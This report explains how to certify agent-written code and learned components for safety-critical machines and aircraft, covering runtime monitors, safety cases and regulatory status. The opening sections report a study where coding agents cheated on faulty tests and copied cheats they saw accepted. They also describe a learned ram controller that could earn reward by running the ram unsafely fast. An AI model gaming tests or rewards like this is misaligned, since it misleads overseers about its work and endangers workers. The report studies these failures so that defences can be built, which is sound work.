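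Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test of this kind and told them not to cheat. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents from six models. When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the system had accepted each entry. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

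An AI reviewer did well, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled "rejected", and more cheating gives the reviewer more chances to miss a cheat. If it misses one cheat in 172, it would approve an average of 0.4 cheats per 1,000 submissions when 7% of submissions are cheats, and 2 when 34% are.

The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the percentages do not predict how often agents cheat in ordinary projects. But safety projects do contain wrong tests, and developers can easily act on these results. Rejected code should not stay where other agents can read it. Honest warnings also worked well when the record did not show the cheat as accepted.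 With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Starting a fresh agent for each task should also help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had an empty record.

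### Five versions of one specification

Mistakes that agents make independently can be useful even when the agents are not very independent of one another. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, used Claude to build five versions of a drawing application, four in different programming languages and the fifth for the browser. The work took one developer 120 to 160 evening hours. All five versions read the same specification of about 23,000 lines, and Hickey compared how they behaved.

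The most informative differences exposed gaps in the specification. When a user dragged a colour's saturation down to zero and back up, two versions lost the hue, so green came back as red. The other two native versions kept it. Both readings were reasonable because the specification did not cover the case. Hickey found that the agent confidently picked one interpretation without mentioning the other. Most such gaps appeared as soon as there was a second version to compare.

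The same could happen with LL-31, which requires the controller to switch the valve off if the curtain reports a broken beam. Suppose the cable comes loose and the curtain reports nothing. One agent's code might treat the missing report as "clear" and another's as "broken". Neither contradicts LL-31, but the first would let the ram close on a hand. Testing both versions with the cable unplugged would reveal the missing requirement.

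A drawing application is very different from a safety function, and Hickey does not claim high reliability. The versions share a specification, much of an interpreter and a model's training, and he acknowledges that this weakens their independence. Manual testing also took the largest share of his remaining time.

Safety engineers discussed the project in a mailing-list thread, *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (2026). Jones concluded that the problem of correctness had moved from the code to the specification. Tockey answered that the problem had always been in the specification, since code can only be correct relative to one. He also expected models to repeat common human defects because they learned from human code. Martyn Thomas wanted more research before anyone claimed that the technique was good enough for high-dependability safety applications. The experiment that Ron and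 colleagues published the same month supports his caution.

### Proof that needs no trust in its author

A proof avoids much of the problem of independence. Finding one can be very hard, but a program called a checker can verify it, accepting the proof only if each step follows from the rules. If the checker is sound, it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

For the press, the engineers could turn part of LL-31 into a formal statement: for every possible input, if a beam is broken and the ram is closing when a pass begins, the valve is off when the pass ends. A proof of this statement would cover every input, not only the ones somebody tested, but it would be only one part of the traceability chain.

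| Part of the chain | For the press | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | LL-31 | It may leave out a case, such as a loose cable |
| Formal statement | Broken beam and closing ram imply valve off | It may be weaker than LL-31 |
| Proof | The steps from the code to the statement | Nothing, if a sound checker accepts it |
| Checker | The program that verifies each step | It may contain a bug |
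| Compiled code | The instructions the controller runs | The compiler may have translated the code wrongly |

Some tools search for the proof themselves. One is ESBMC, a verifier surveyed in *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026). It writes out a program's loop a fixed number of times and looks for inputs that would break a stated property. Suppose the property is that the valve must be off by the end of the second pass that reads a broken beam. With the dust filter in place, two passes are enough to find a counterexample in which both passes read a broken beam and the valve is still on. If the tool finds nothing, it has shown only that the first few passes are safe. To cover every later pass, it can use k-induction, which adds a proof that if the property holds for several passes in a row, it holds for the next one. Dantas and colleagues, who include the tool's lead developer, list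 compliance with safety standards among the open challenges.

The formal statement is the weakest part of the chain. *Path2Spec* (2026) reran an earlier system for generating specifications and found that many of its "verified" specifications were empty, requiring either nothing of the result or only that "true" be true. That system used GPT-3.5, an older model, and newer systems do far better. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average precision of 96.8%, which measures whether the specifications are correct, and a recall of 89.0%, which measures whether they are strong enough. But the missing 11% could include the condition that matters. *Djinnlang* (2026) observes that languages with built-in proof checking do not force a specification to be complete.

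The statement about check_curtain also has gaps. A function that always keeps the valve off would satisfy it, although the press would never make a part. The statement also leaves out time, so a proof would still hold if the controller ran the loop once a second. An engineer therefore has to compare the statement with LL-31 and decide whether anything is missing. This takes much less work than reviewing a long proof or thousands of lines of code, but no checker can do it. Someone also has to judge whether LL-31 is the right requirement and whether the real curtain behaves as the proof assumes.

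Formal proof fits the existing rules fairly well. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* already refers applicants to DO-333, the aviation supplement on formal methods, and IEC 61508 gives formal proof as an example of the highest degree of rigour. The proof checker would count as a verification tool, but it is far easier to qualify than the agent because it is ordinary software that doesn't change from month to month. Engineers would still test on the real controller, because a proof about the source code does not cover the compiler or the hardware.

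### Ladkin's objection

Some safety engineers reject the idea that code from a language model can satisfy safety standards. In July 2025, Ladkin wrote that the quick answer anybody would give for IEC 61508, DO-178C or ISO 26262 is "no". He pointed out that Part 3 of IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements. A model might hallucinate that it had met them all, but nobody would take the claim seriously.

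He is right that the agent's own claim is worthless as evidence, but the developer doesn't have to rely on it. An engineer can write or review the 50-odd documents, run the tests and sign the results, and the assessor can then judge the evidence as usual. The objection works against a company that hands the entire job to an agent, but is much less persuasive against one that uses an agent to draft check_curtain.

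Chambers, in reply to Ladkin, expected test plans, traceability analysis and safety cases to fade away. He suggested certifying the model instead, using evidence such as the volume and diversity of its training data and its hours in a simulator without anomalies. For a coding agent, this would be a poor substitute for those documents. Such evidence gives an average over many tasks, but the assessor of the press needs to know about one function and can find out by reading it.

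The law may also continue to require the documents. In a reply to Ladkin in the same thread, Ellims noted that binding United Nations regulations on vehicle brakes and steering require manufacturers to make specific documents available to the licensing authorities, and that these correspond closely to the ones in ISO 26262. A brake manufacturer would have to produce them whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

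## Can a safety argument do without a trace into the learned part?

Engineers can complete the trace matrix for code that an agent wrote, but not for a learned part that runs in the machine. But they can stop safety from depending on the learned part by adding a conventional monitor that overrides it. If no such monitor is possible, they have to argue from other evidence that the learned part is safe enough.

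### A monitor for the press

The agent that learned to control the ram's speed could earn more points by running the ram too fast to stop in time. Suppose the press keeps its light curtain, and the engineers add a few lines of ordinary code that switch the valve off whenever the ram exceeds a set speed.

SYS-4 allows 150 ms for a stop. The curtain can take 20 ms and the controller 30 ms, which leaves 100 ms. If the valve needs 40 ms to close, the ram has 60 ms to brake. Braking at 5 m/s², it can lose 0.3 m/s in that time, so it must never go faster than 0.3 m/s.

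The monitor has to act before the ram reaches that speed. It may wait 10 ms for the next reading and take another 10 ms to finish its pass, and the valve then needs its 40 ms. If the agent can accelerate the ram at 2 m/s², the ram gains 0.12 m/s in those 60 ms. The engineers therefore write:

MON-1: The monitor shall switch the valve off within 20 ms if the speed of the ram exceeds 0.18 m/s.

MON-1 traces up to SYS-4 and down to a short function with its own test. The engineers don't need trace links into the agent, because no speed the agent chooses can violate SYS-4 while the monitor works. The monitor reduces production, since the agent can't use speeds between 0.18 and 0.3 m/s. Limiting the drive's acceleration to 0.5 m/s² would raise the threshold to 0.27 m/s and recover most of the lost production.

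The same approach works for much of the restart agent's job. Ordinary code could refuse a start command unless the operator has pressed "ready", the curtain is clear and the controller reports no fault code on a fixed list. Even if a note about a late order then made the agent request a restart too early, the ram would not move.

### How ISO 26262 splits a requirement

Part 9 of ISO 26262 has formal rules for dividing a safety requirement between two elements, known as ASIL decomposition. Each element must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. The developer may then build them to lower levels:

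| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

QM (quality management) means ordinary good practice without the standard's safety measures. Trace links are mandatory from ASIL A upwards, so only the splits with QM help a learned part much. If a carmaker split an ASIL D requirement into B + B, the network would still need ASIL B evidence. With D + QM, the network is at QM and the conventional monitor has to meet the full ASIL D requirement.

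IEC 61508 has a similar rule. Two independent elements that are each good enough for SIL 2 can together serve a SIL 3 function, but a developer would first have to show that the network is good enough for SIL 2.

Independence means that no single cause can make both elements fail and that a fault in one can't spread to the other. On the press, the agent and the monitor might read the same speed sensor. If the sensor slips and reports half the true speed, a ram moving at 0.34 m/s appears to move at 0.17 m/s, and the monitor does nothing. If the agent and monitor share a computer, the agent might overwrite the monitor's memory or use so much processing time that the monitor misses its 10 ms cycle. A language-model agent also must not have a tool that can change the threshold.

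A separate controller and sensor would deal with most of this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) instead proposes partitioned software with a run-time assurance switch. In such designs, a learned controller normally steers, and the switch transfers control to a simpler one when a monitor detects a problem.

### Where a monitor is not enough

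The speed monitor is simple because the danger depends on one number that a sensor can measure. The camera network has no such number, so a monitor for it would have to detect hands itself, which ordinary code can't do from the image. The engineers could put the light curtain back, but the curtain would then perform the safety function and the camera would be an extra.

A monitor also needs a safe action to trigger when it intervenes. If it stops the ram, the factory loses one part, but an aircraft that has just touched down can't stop steering. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to bring an aircraft back to the runway's centre line. Their hazard assessment rates both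 incorrect steering and loss of steering as catastrophic, so switching the networks off is not a safe response.

The design has three cameras, each with its own network. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The requirement specifies no action after the announcement, and an announcement is of little use in the variant with no human to take over.

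Comparing the networks also can't reveal an error they all make. The network Paul and colleagues examined had a squared error of 2.7 to 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. Darkness affects all three cameras at once, so the networks could agree on the wrong position.

### What does a safety case contain?

If the machine's safety has to rest on the learned part, the developer needs a safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to write one. Goal Structuring Notation draws the argument as a tree of goals, strategies and evidence, while the other format uses claims, arguments and evidence. AMLAS produces arguments in Goal Structuring Notation.

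UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, makes the safety case the developer's main deliverable. It lists topics and known pitfalls that the case must address and requires independent assessment, but it sets no pass marks and prescribes no technology. A developer can therefore leave out trace links into a network if the case convincingly addresses their absence.

For the press with a camera, a short safety case might look like this:

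| Step | Claim or evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The press is acceptably safe to feed by hand | C2 |
| C2 | When a hand enters while the ram is closing, the ram stops in time on at least 99.99% of occasions | C3 and C4 |
| C3 | If the network reports the hand in time, the ram stops in time | Trace links from SYS-4 to the controller's code, and stopping tests |
| C4 | The network reports the hand in time on at least 99.99% of occasions | E5 and C6 |
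| E5 | The network was never late in 30,000 independent test movements | Test report |
| C6 | The test movements are representative of those in the factories | Records of gloves, lighting and materials |

The missing trace link would have supported C4. For the light curtain, an engineer could support the equivalent claim by comparing check_curtain with LL-31. Here, the support for C4 has to come from E5 and C6 instead, and C6 is much weaker than E5.

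Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 to make such weaknesses harder to overlook. It allows five kinds of step in an argument. Moving from C1 to C2 is concretion, which makes a vague claim specific. Splitting C2 into C3 and C4 is decomposition. Getting from 30,000 clean tests to 99.99% is calculation, and attaching the test report is evidence incorporation. The fifth, substitution, replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one. C6 is a side claim, which justifies one of the steps.

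Developers must also look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. One defeater for C6 is that a factory may issue only black gloves. The engineers can answer it with 30,000 more tests, exclude black gloves from the conditions of use, or openly accept the remaining risk.

The aim is to be so confident in the judgement that no credible new information would overturn it. That seems realistic for C3 but very ambitious for C4, where a new kind of glove might overturn it.

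Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, point out that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to check that an argument covers everything. Their template divides development into requirements, testing and use after release, and covers each phase under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. The template brings back part of the checklist that safety cases were meant to replace, but whoever writes an argument needs help noticing what is missing.

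### The Overarching Properties

In aviation, a group that the FAA brought together looked for a small set of properties that would be sufficient for approval, however the developer had built the system. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, set out the result:

- **Intent:** The written description of what the system should do is correct and complete with respect to what its stakeholders need, including for safety.
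- **Correctness:** The system does what the description calls for under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** Any part of the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity covers the ground of backward traceability and structural coverage. The dust filter and the service mode would both fail it.

Nobody can reliably trace the parts of a neural network to requirements, so Paul and colleagues list every way the network could contribute to a hazard. They address each one with a requirement on the network's component or on something downstream, such as the flight management system. If the list is complete, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact, whatever that part does.

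The argument is valid, but it needs a complete list of failure conditions, and Paul and colleagues concede that completeness is difficult to prove for a system in the real world. Their low-level requirement has the same limitation. It requires the training data to include all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions, but engineers may not know of every such variation.

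*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) criticises the properties as too abstract to be a complete means of compliance. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, reply that the abstraction is deliberate and list trials on a wide range of systems. They also report that the FAA group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for judging whether a system has the properties. Case studies revealed flaws in that approach, so the group published the properties without criteria. An applicant must now both justify the objectives and show that the system meets them, so the regulator has more to judge.

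The trials on neural networks had mixed results. For a network that monitors the health of a backup battery, engineers established innocuity but could not fully show intent or correctness, because they weren't sure that the data was representative. They could establish innocuity despite this because a failure of that system would have only minor consequences. In a trial on a peripheral detection system, the operating conditions were hard to specify and to cover with tests.

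A collision-avoidance network was a more favourable case because it imitates a table of advice that engineers had already validated, so they could use formal verification and run-time safety nets. Overall, the trials are better evidence that the properties help engineers find gaps than that they help close them.

### From a safety target to an error rate

Paul and colleagues leave open how to quantify a network's failure probability so that engineers can write requirements to deal with it. The same problem applies to the press, because its 99.99% detection rate does not follow from SYS-4.

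*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a rate of this kind for a system that warns pilots about "no entry" signs during taxiing. The safety assessment allows the detection component to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the component confirms the sign only if the network finds it in at least 6 of them.

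If the network misses a sign in any one image with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images the network misses. With *p* = 0.1, the result is about 0.00005, a quarter of the limit. The result reaches the limit at *p* = 0.124. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing, which leaves some margin.

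The margin also determines the size of the test. Pai wants the measured rate to be within 0.012 of the true rate, which is half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. A standard inequality gives the number of independent images:

*n* ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

An assessor could follow these numbers from the hazard down to the network's test report. The method gives the network's error rate a parent requirement but provides no link to anything inside the network.

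The main weakness is the assumption of independence. If a sign is dirty, the network may miss it in all 12 images. In the extreme case, the network misses a sign in either all 12 images or none, so a miss rate of 0.1 means it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He argues that engineers may assume independence when they set the requirements but not when they verify them, and that they must test the whole component with realistic image sequences. By the rule for failure-free tests, they would need about 15,000 different approaches without a missed sign to be 95% confident of meeting the limit.

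Stricter targets make the difference much larger. For a limit of one in a billion, the scale aviation uses for catastrophic failures, the formula would accept a network that misses 2% of images. Demonstrating that limit by testing whole approaches would take about three billion approaches. An assessor should therefore be very suspicious of an argument that reaches such a figure by multiplying error rates for single images.

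Pai also leaves out false alarms and cases where the network mistakes something else for the sign, and says this makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Do safety cases predict accidents?

A developer who writes a safety case usually wants to sell the system, and people easily find evidence for what they already believe. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has not solved in practice. Defeaters help only if someone has a reason to look for damaging ones.

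The best-known example, which involved no AI, is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that assuming the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case.

Another criticism is that nobody knows how well a safety case predicts accidents. Chambers (2025), in *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, quotes a paper in which Johansson and Koopman argue that developers can show the predictive power of their safety cases only by citing experts who think the prescribed rigour should be enough. Jones (2025) replied in the same thread that this sounded like how things already work for conventional systems.

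Jones has a point, and it also applies to trace matrices. Koopman (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, accepts that engineers struggle to explain rigorously why the old methods work. But he notes that these methods can be justified in hindsight, and he is wary of going through decades of mishaps to find out whether new ones work. His view seems better, because only the old methods have a long record, even though we don't know why either approach works.

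Chambers thinks the standards work because customers' contracts make payment depend on compliance. In his experience, companies knew good practice but did not follow it otherwise. If he is right, replacing prescribed steps with arguments is risky, because a developer who proposes the objectives can leave out the expensive ones, and it is harder for a customer to refuse payment over a weak argument than over a missing document.

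Developers can at least test a safety case's predictions. Johansson and Koopman propose safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold that determines whether a claim still holds. The press's maker could run the camera alongside the light curtain for a time, while the curtain still controls the stop. If a hand breaks the curtain while the ram is closing and the network reports it late or not at all, that counts as a failure against C4. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of five or more failures in 10,000 entries would be less than 0.4%. Five failures would be a good reason to reject C4, and the maker would learn this before removing the curtain.

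### When the system keeps changing

A safety case and an assessor's approval each cover one version of a system. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, argues that document-based certification that takes years can't work for models that developers update weekly or daily. He proposes a safety case that software maintains. Each claim becomes a record containing a measurement, the conditions it applies to and a hash that ties the evidence to an exact version of the model. The software combines these records by fixed rules and blocks a release if the result breaks the safety policy.

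Such a system could test the restart agent in a set of situations after every update and reject any version that restarted the ram wrongly. It would also stop anyone from presenting an old test report as evidence for a new model. But someone has to check the rules for combining records, because those rules are themselves safety arguments.

In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and a rule he calls conservative gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. Suppose the scores are the shares of disturbed inputs that each model gets right, and the pair succeeds only when both are right. The pair's true score could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so the rule can overstate it.

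An assessor might approve the rules and tests once instead of approving every new model. That would be a reasonable compromise for small updates, but it assumes the old tests still cover what the new model might do wrong. A new version of a language model could misread a fault message that nobody had thought to test because no earlier version had trouble with it.

A conventional monitor avoids much of this problem. A new version of the ram-speed agent leaves MON-1, its code and its test unchanged. The factory could update the agent every week without repeating the speed calculation, unless somebody also fitted a drive that could accelerate the ram at more than 2 m/s².

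## What have regulators and assessors said and approved so far?

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, has agreed with one company on how to show that a neural network meets the agency's rules. The network suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed general rules for AI but has not finished them. Both regulators are starting with models that no longer learn, in functions where a mistake would do limited harm.

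### Which documents are binding?

The EU's AI Act is law, and has been in force since 1 August 2024, with duties that start in stages. As EASA explained in its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. The Act's requirements therefore reach aircraft through aviation rules, which EASA is still writing. The other documents range from proposals to an agreement with a single company:

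| Document | Kind | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications from EASA | 10 November 2025 | Comments closed in March; responses still pending in September |
| Second NPA | Planned proposal from EASA | Planned for 2026 | Still to come in September |
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | EASA guidance | March 2024 | Available to early applicants |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Proposed EASA guidance | 3 June 2026 | Comments closed on 12 August |
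| Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance | FAA strategy | August 2024 | No detailed certification rules |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Open consultation in August and September 2025 | Still a draft in late October |
| Issue paper SP06883WI-Q | FAA agreement with Collins Aerospace | By late 2025 | Approved |

EASA and the FAA can both consider a product before new rules are written. EASA can set special conditions, extra requirements for a feature that existing rules do not cover, and record in a "certification review item" how the applicant will meet them. The FAA does much the same with issue papers. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Jon Damush, head of the avionics company uAvionix, pointed to a recurring phrase in US regulations, "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator", during a panel discussion at a business-aviation convention. He called it a skeleton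 key because it allows a developer who can demonstrate safety to get a new technology approved.

### What is EASA willing to consider?

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, EASA wants usable guidance in place before it approves the first applications. At first it will accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and only in items below assurance levels A and B, the two highest. It set these limits because operating experience and accepted assurance methods are lacking, so it may relax them later.

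EASA also refuses to lower the level of a learned part just because it is a small piece of a larger system. Its limits exclude the networks in the Level A runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied, however good their safety argument. The FAA sponsored that study as research, and its publication does not mean the FAA would approve such a system.

EASA concedes that developers may find it difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level, as they do for conventional systems. It still wants a clear link between the evidence and the aviation safety assessment. Its paper suggests questions that authorities could put to an applicant, including how the developer selected and labelled the data and verified that the model performs its intended function. None of these questions is about which part of a model fulfils which requirement.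 EASA seems to have given up on that link and to want evidence about the data and the model's overall behaviour instead.

A developer also has to get each later change accepted. EASA told a trade magazine (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*) that learning has to take place offline, with new versions introduced through controlled and documented changes. Moving the same model to a different computer requires an analysis of which assurance objectives to reassess. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing an air taxi, told the panel in Evans that he hopes for periodic updates without full recertification, but that regulators and industry still have to define how this would work.

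### NPA 2025-07 and its follow-up

EASA's first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, a Notice of Proposed Amendment, contains detailed specifications. EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and wants a framework it can later extend to other parts of aviation.

EASA's proposal sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems cooperate with a person and may act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with limited or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from Levels A to E in DO-178C, which depend on the harm a failure could do, so a developer has to know both. The cruising-altitude network, for example, would be Level 1 on EASA's scale and is Level D under DO-178C.

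NPA 2025-07 covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it can exclude even fairly simple systems. The camera network on the press, for example, outputs only "hand" or "clear", but the ram has to stop within 150 ms, which is too fast for anyone to intervene. An equivalent system on an aircraft would therefore probably count as Level 3.

Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the individual fields of aviation. EASA intends the second proposal to link the general specifications to existing aviation regulations. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described that proposal as still to come.

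The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter approach. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable aboard aircraft. It also wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as any other system. If regulators applied DO-178C literally, they would have to keep large neural networks out of everything above Level D. The association may be content with that outcome, but EASA plans to ask for other evidence at Level C instead.

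EASA's timetable for more independent systems is long. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Level 2 systems, or for Level 3 systems that a person can override. He gave a date of 2050 for systems that nobody can override. Forecasts that far ahead are probably unreliable in this field, but they suggest that EASA is in no great hurry.

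### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA is starting with individual applications and working towards general rules. Its research advisory committee recommended in 2022 that it start work on AI assurance. The FAA (2024) says it began writing its AI assurance roadmap in May 2023 and held two discussions with industry before releasing it in August 2024.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list seven guiding principles. The FAA wants developers to:

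- use existing aviation safety processes unless these are clearly insufficient
- adopt AI only if they can assure its safety, and preferably where it improves on what exists
- avoid treating AI as a person, so that designers and developers remain accountable
- distinguish "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which adapts in service
- start with narrow functions of low criticality and expand as confidence grows
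- gain early experience where the risk is lower, as with experimental aircraft, drones or cargo flights
- rely on standards that industry agrees by consensus

Bezzecchi and colleagues write that, under the principle about accountability, certification will require showing that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. Yet Cofer, one of the three authors, had told a conference in 2023 that traceability objectives are "irrelevant" for neural networks, arguing that neither the weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices that anyone can trace to a specific requirement.

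These positions are compatible if it is enough to trace a decision to a requirement on the whole model, such as tracing the camera network's failure to detect a hand to ML-1. They conflict if an engineer must also identify which part of the network caused the failure. The roadmap's principle is too general to settle this, so the FAA will have to decide it in individual projects.

The FAA has also been preparing an Automation Framework, with principles and definitions for approving all types of highly automated aircraft. Head (2025), reporting on a preview of the framework for The Air Current, writes that the agency does not assume full autonomy is inevitable or that automation is always safer.

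### A network that suggests a cruising altitude

Collins Aerospace brought the FAA a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude to a pilot. A conventional algorithm takes a lot of computing, and Collins used a compact neural network instead. Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel in Evans that the function was not a new capability and that the company's goal was to test the path to certification. Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year.

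The function is Level D because it only gives advice and the pilot always makes the decision. Collins and the FAA chose a low-risk function so they could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. The model is frozen after training, and Ford stressed that the same input always gives the same output.

Collins began with a white paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its contents under three headings. The last column shows what an assessor could link to each kind of evidence.

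| Evidence | Contents | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Design and intended use | The network's architecture and its ODD | The function to the conditions in which it must work |
| Training | Where the data came from, how Collins selected it, the training procedure, tools and settings | The trained network to its data |
| Verification | Test results on accuracy, reliability and the criteria for the advisory function | The network's requirements to its tests |

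The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The agreement establishes that these kinds of evidence can satisfy the airworthiness requirements for this network. It applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA held the network to the same safety benchmarks as equivalent conventional software, even though it is only a sub-component of the software.

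An issue paper of this kind is an agreement on how to show compliance, not a certificate for a product. The company still has to produce the evidence, and the FAA still has to accept it. It is fairer to say the project shows that the FAA will agree on a way to show compliance than to conclude, as Bezzecchi and colleagues do, that it demonstrates new machine-learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes. Cofer and Ford both work for Collins, which has an obvious interest in the stronger conclusion.

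The agreement also does not address the hardest part of the traceability problem. DO-178C requires no trace links to low-level requirements or source code at Level D, so the FAA did not have to decide what could replace them, though it would have to at Level C.

The function was also well suited to testing, because engineers can use a conventional algorithm to calculate the right answer for any flight. If the network and the algorithm never differ by more than 1,000 feet on a million independent simulated flights, engineers can be 95% confident that a larger difference would occur on fewer than about 3 flights in a million, for the same mix of flights. Engineers working on the press have no algorithm that recognises hands, so somebody has to label every image.

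Finally, Level D depends on the pilot noticing a bad suggestion. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. This is probably a small worry for a suggested cruising altitude, but it would be a larger one if a company used the same argument to justify Level D for a system whose mistakes are hard to see.

### Has EASA approved anything?

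In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, told a conference that the agency's framework would allow a Level 1 system to be certified in 2025, according to *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024). Bezzecchi and colleagues later wrote that several manufacturers and suppliers had applied and that the first formal approvals should come by the end of 2025.

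By September 2026, EASA had probably not approved a product that uses AI, or could not yet talk about an approval. When it listed its recent AI work for other regulators that month, it named two versions of the Concept Paper, the rule proposal, a research project on approving machine learning and its work on ethics, but no approved product. A first approval would have interested that audience more than anything else on the list.

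EASA held an "AI Olympics" that month and picked 10 finalists from 50 entries. AVweb reports that one finalist was a cockpit system for comparing options during decisions, and another was a tool to help engineers with certification. Conference visitors voted on the medals, which are not evidence of compliance with any standard.

### Evidence about the model or about the process?

The two regulators also seem to value different evidence. EASA's learning assurance covers how a developer collects data, trains a model and checks each step, and the draft industry standard, ED-324, takes a similar approach. The FAA is concerned that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the model installed in the aircraft. In meetings with industry, it has set out six characteristics of a trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA expects applicants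 to write requirements based on these characteristics and show how the deployed system meets each requirement.

The toy camera network can illustrate all six. Its inputs are *s* (share of the opening filled) and *b* (brightness), and its threshold is 0.3.

| Characteristic | What it measures | For the camera network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data | All four training images right |
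| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD and outside it | If a lamp fails and *b* falls to 0.05, it misses a hand that fills half the opening |
| Expected error | How often or how far the model is wrong on new inputs | Misses per 10,000 new images of hands |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence in fewer than one miss in 10,000, after 30,000 independent images without one |
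| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | See below |
| Data completeness | Whether the data covers all valid inputs | Four training images in a grid of 100 cells |

For the bare hand (*s* = 0.5, *b* = 0.8), the output is 0.65. Darkening the image by 0.1 lowers the output to 0.60, still far above the threshold. For a hand in a brown glove (*s* = 0.5, *b* = 0.35), the output is 0.35, and the same darkening lowers it to 0.25, so the network misses the hand. The network is twice as sensitive to brightness with the glove, so an applicant who measured sensitivity only on bare hands would report half the right figure.

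An assessor can check most of these characteristics by running the finished model, without trusting the developer's account of how it was built. This is an advantage because two networks with identical process records can still behave differently.

But the FAA cannot dispense with the process entirely. The confidence figure is meaningful only if the 30,000 images resemble those in service and none of them were used in training, and an assessor has to establish both from the records. Data completeness is also a property of the data rather than the deployed model. A developer who wants both US and European approval should probably prepare both kinds of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint projects and want each regulator to accept the other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement. They warn that duplicated certification could otherwise make the technology too expensive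 to use.

### ED-324, the standard that is always nearly finished

Both regulators took part in the joint committee that is drafting ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983. If they endorse the standard, it could become a common means of compliance, as DO-178C did.

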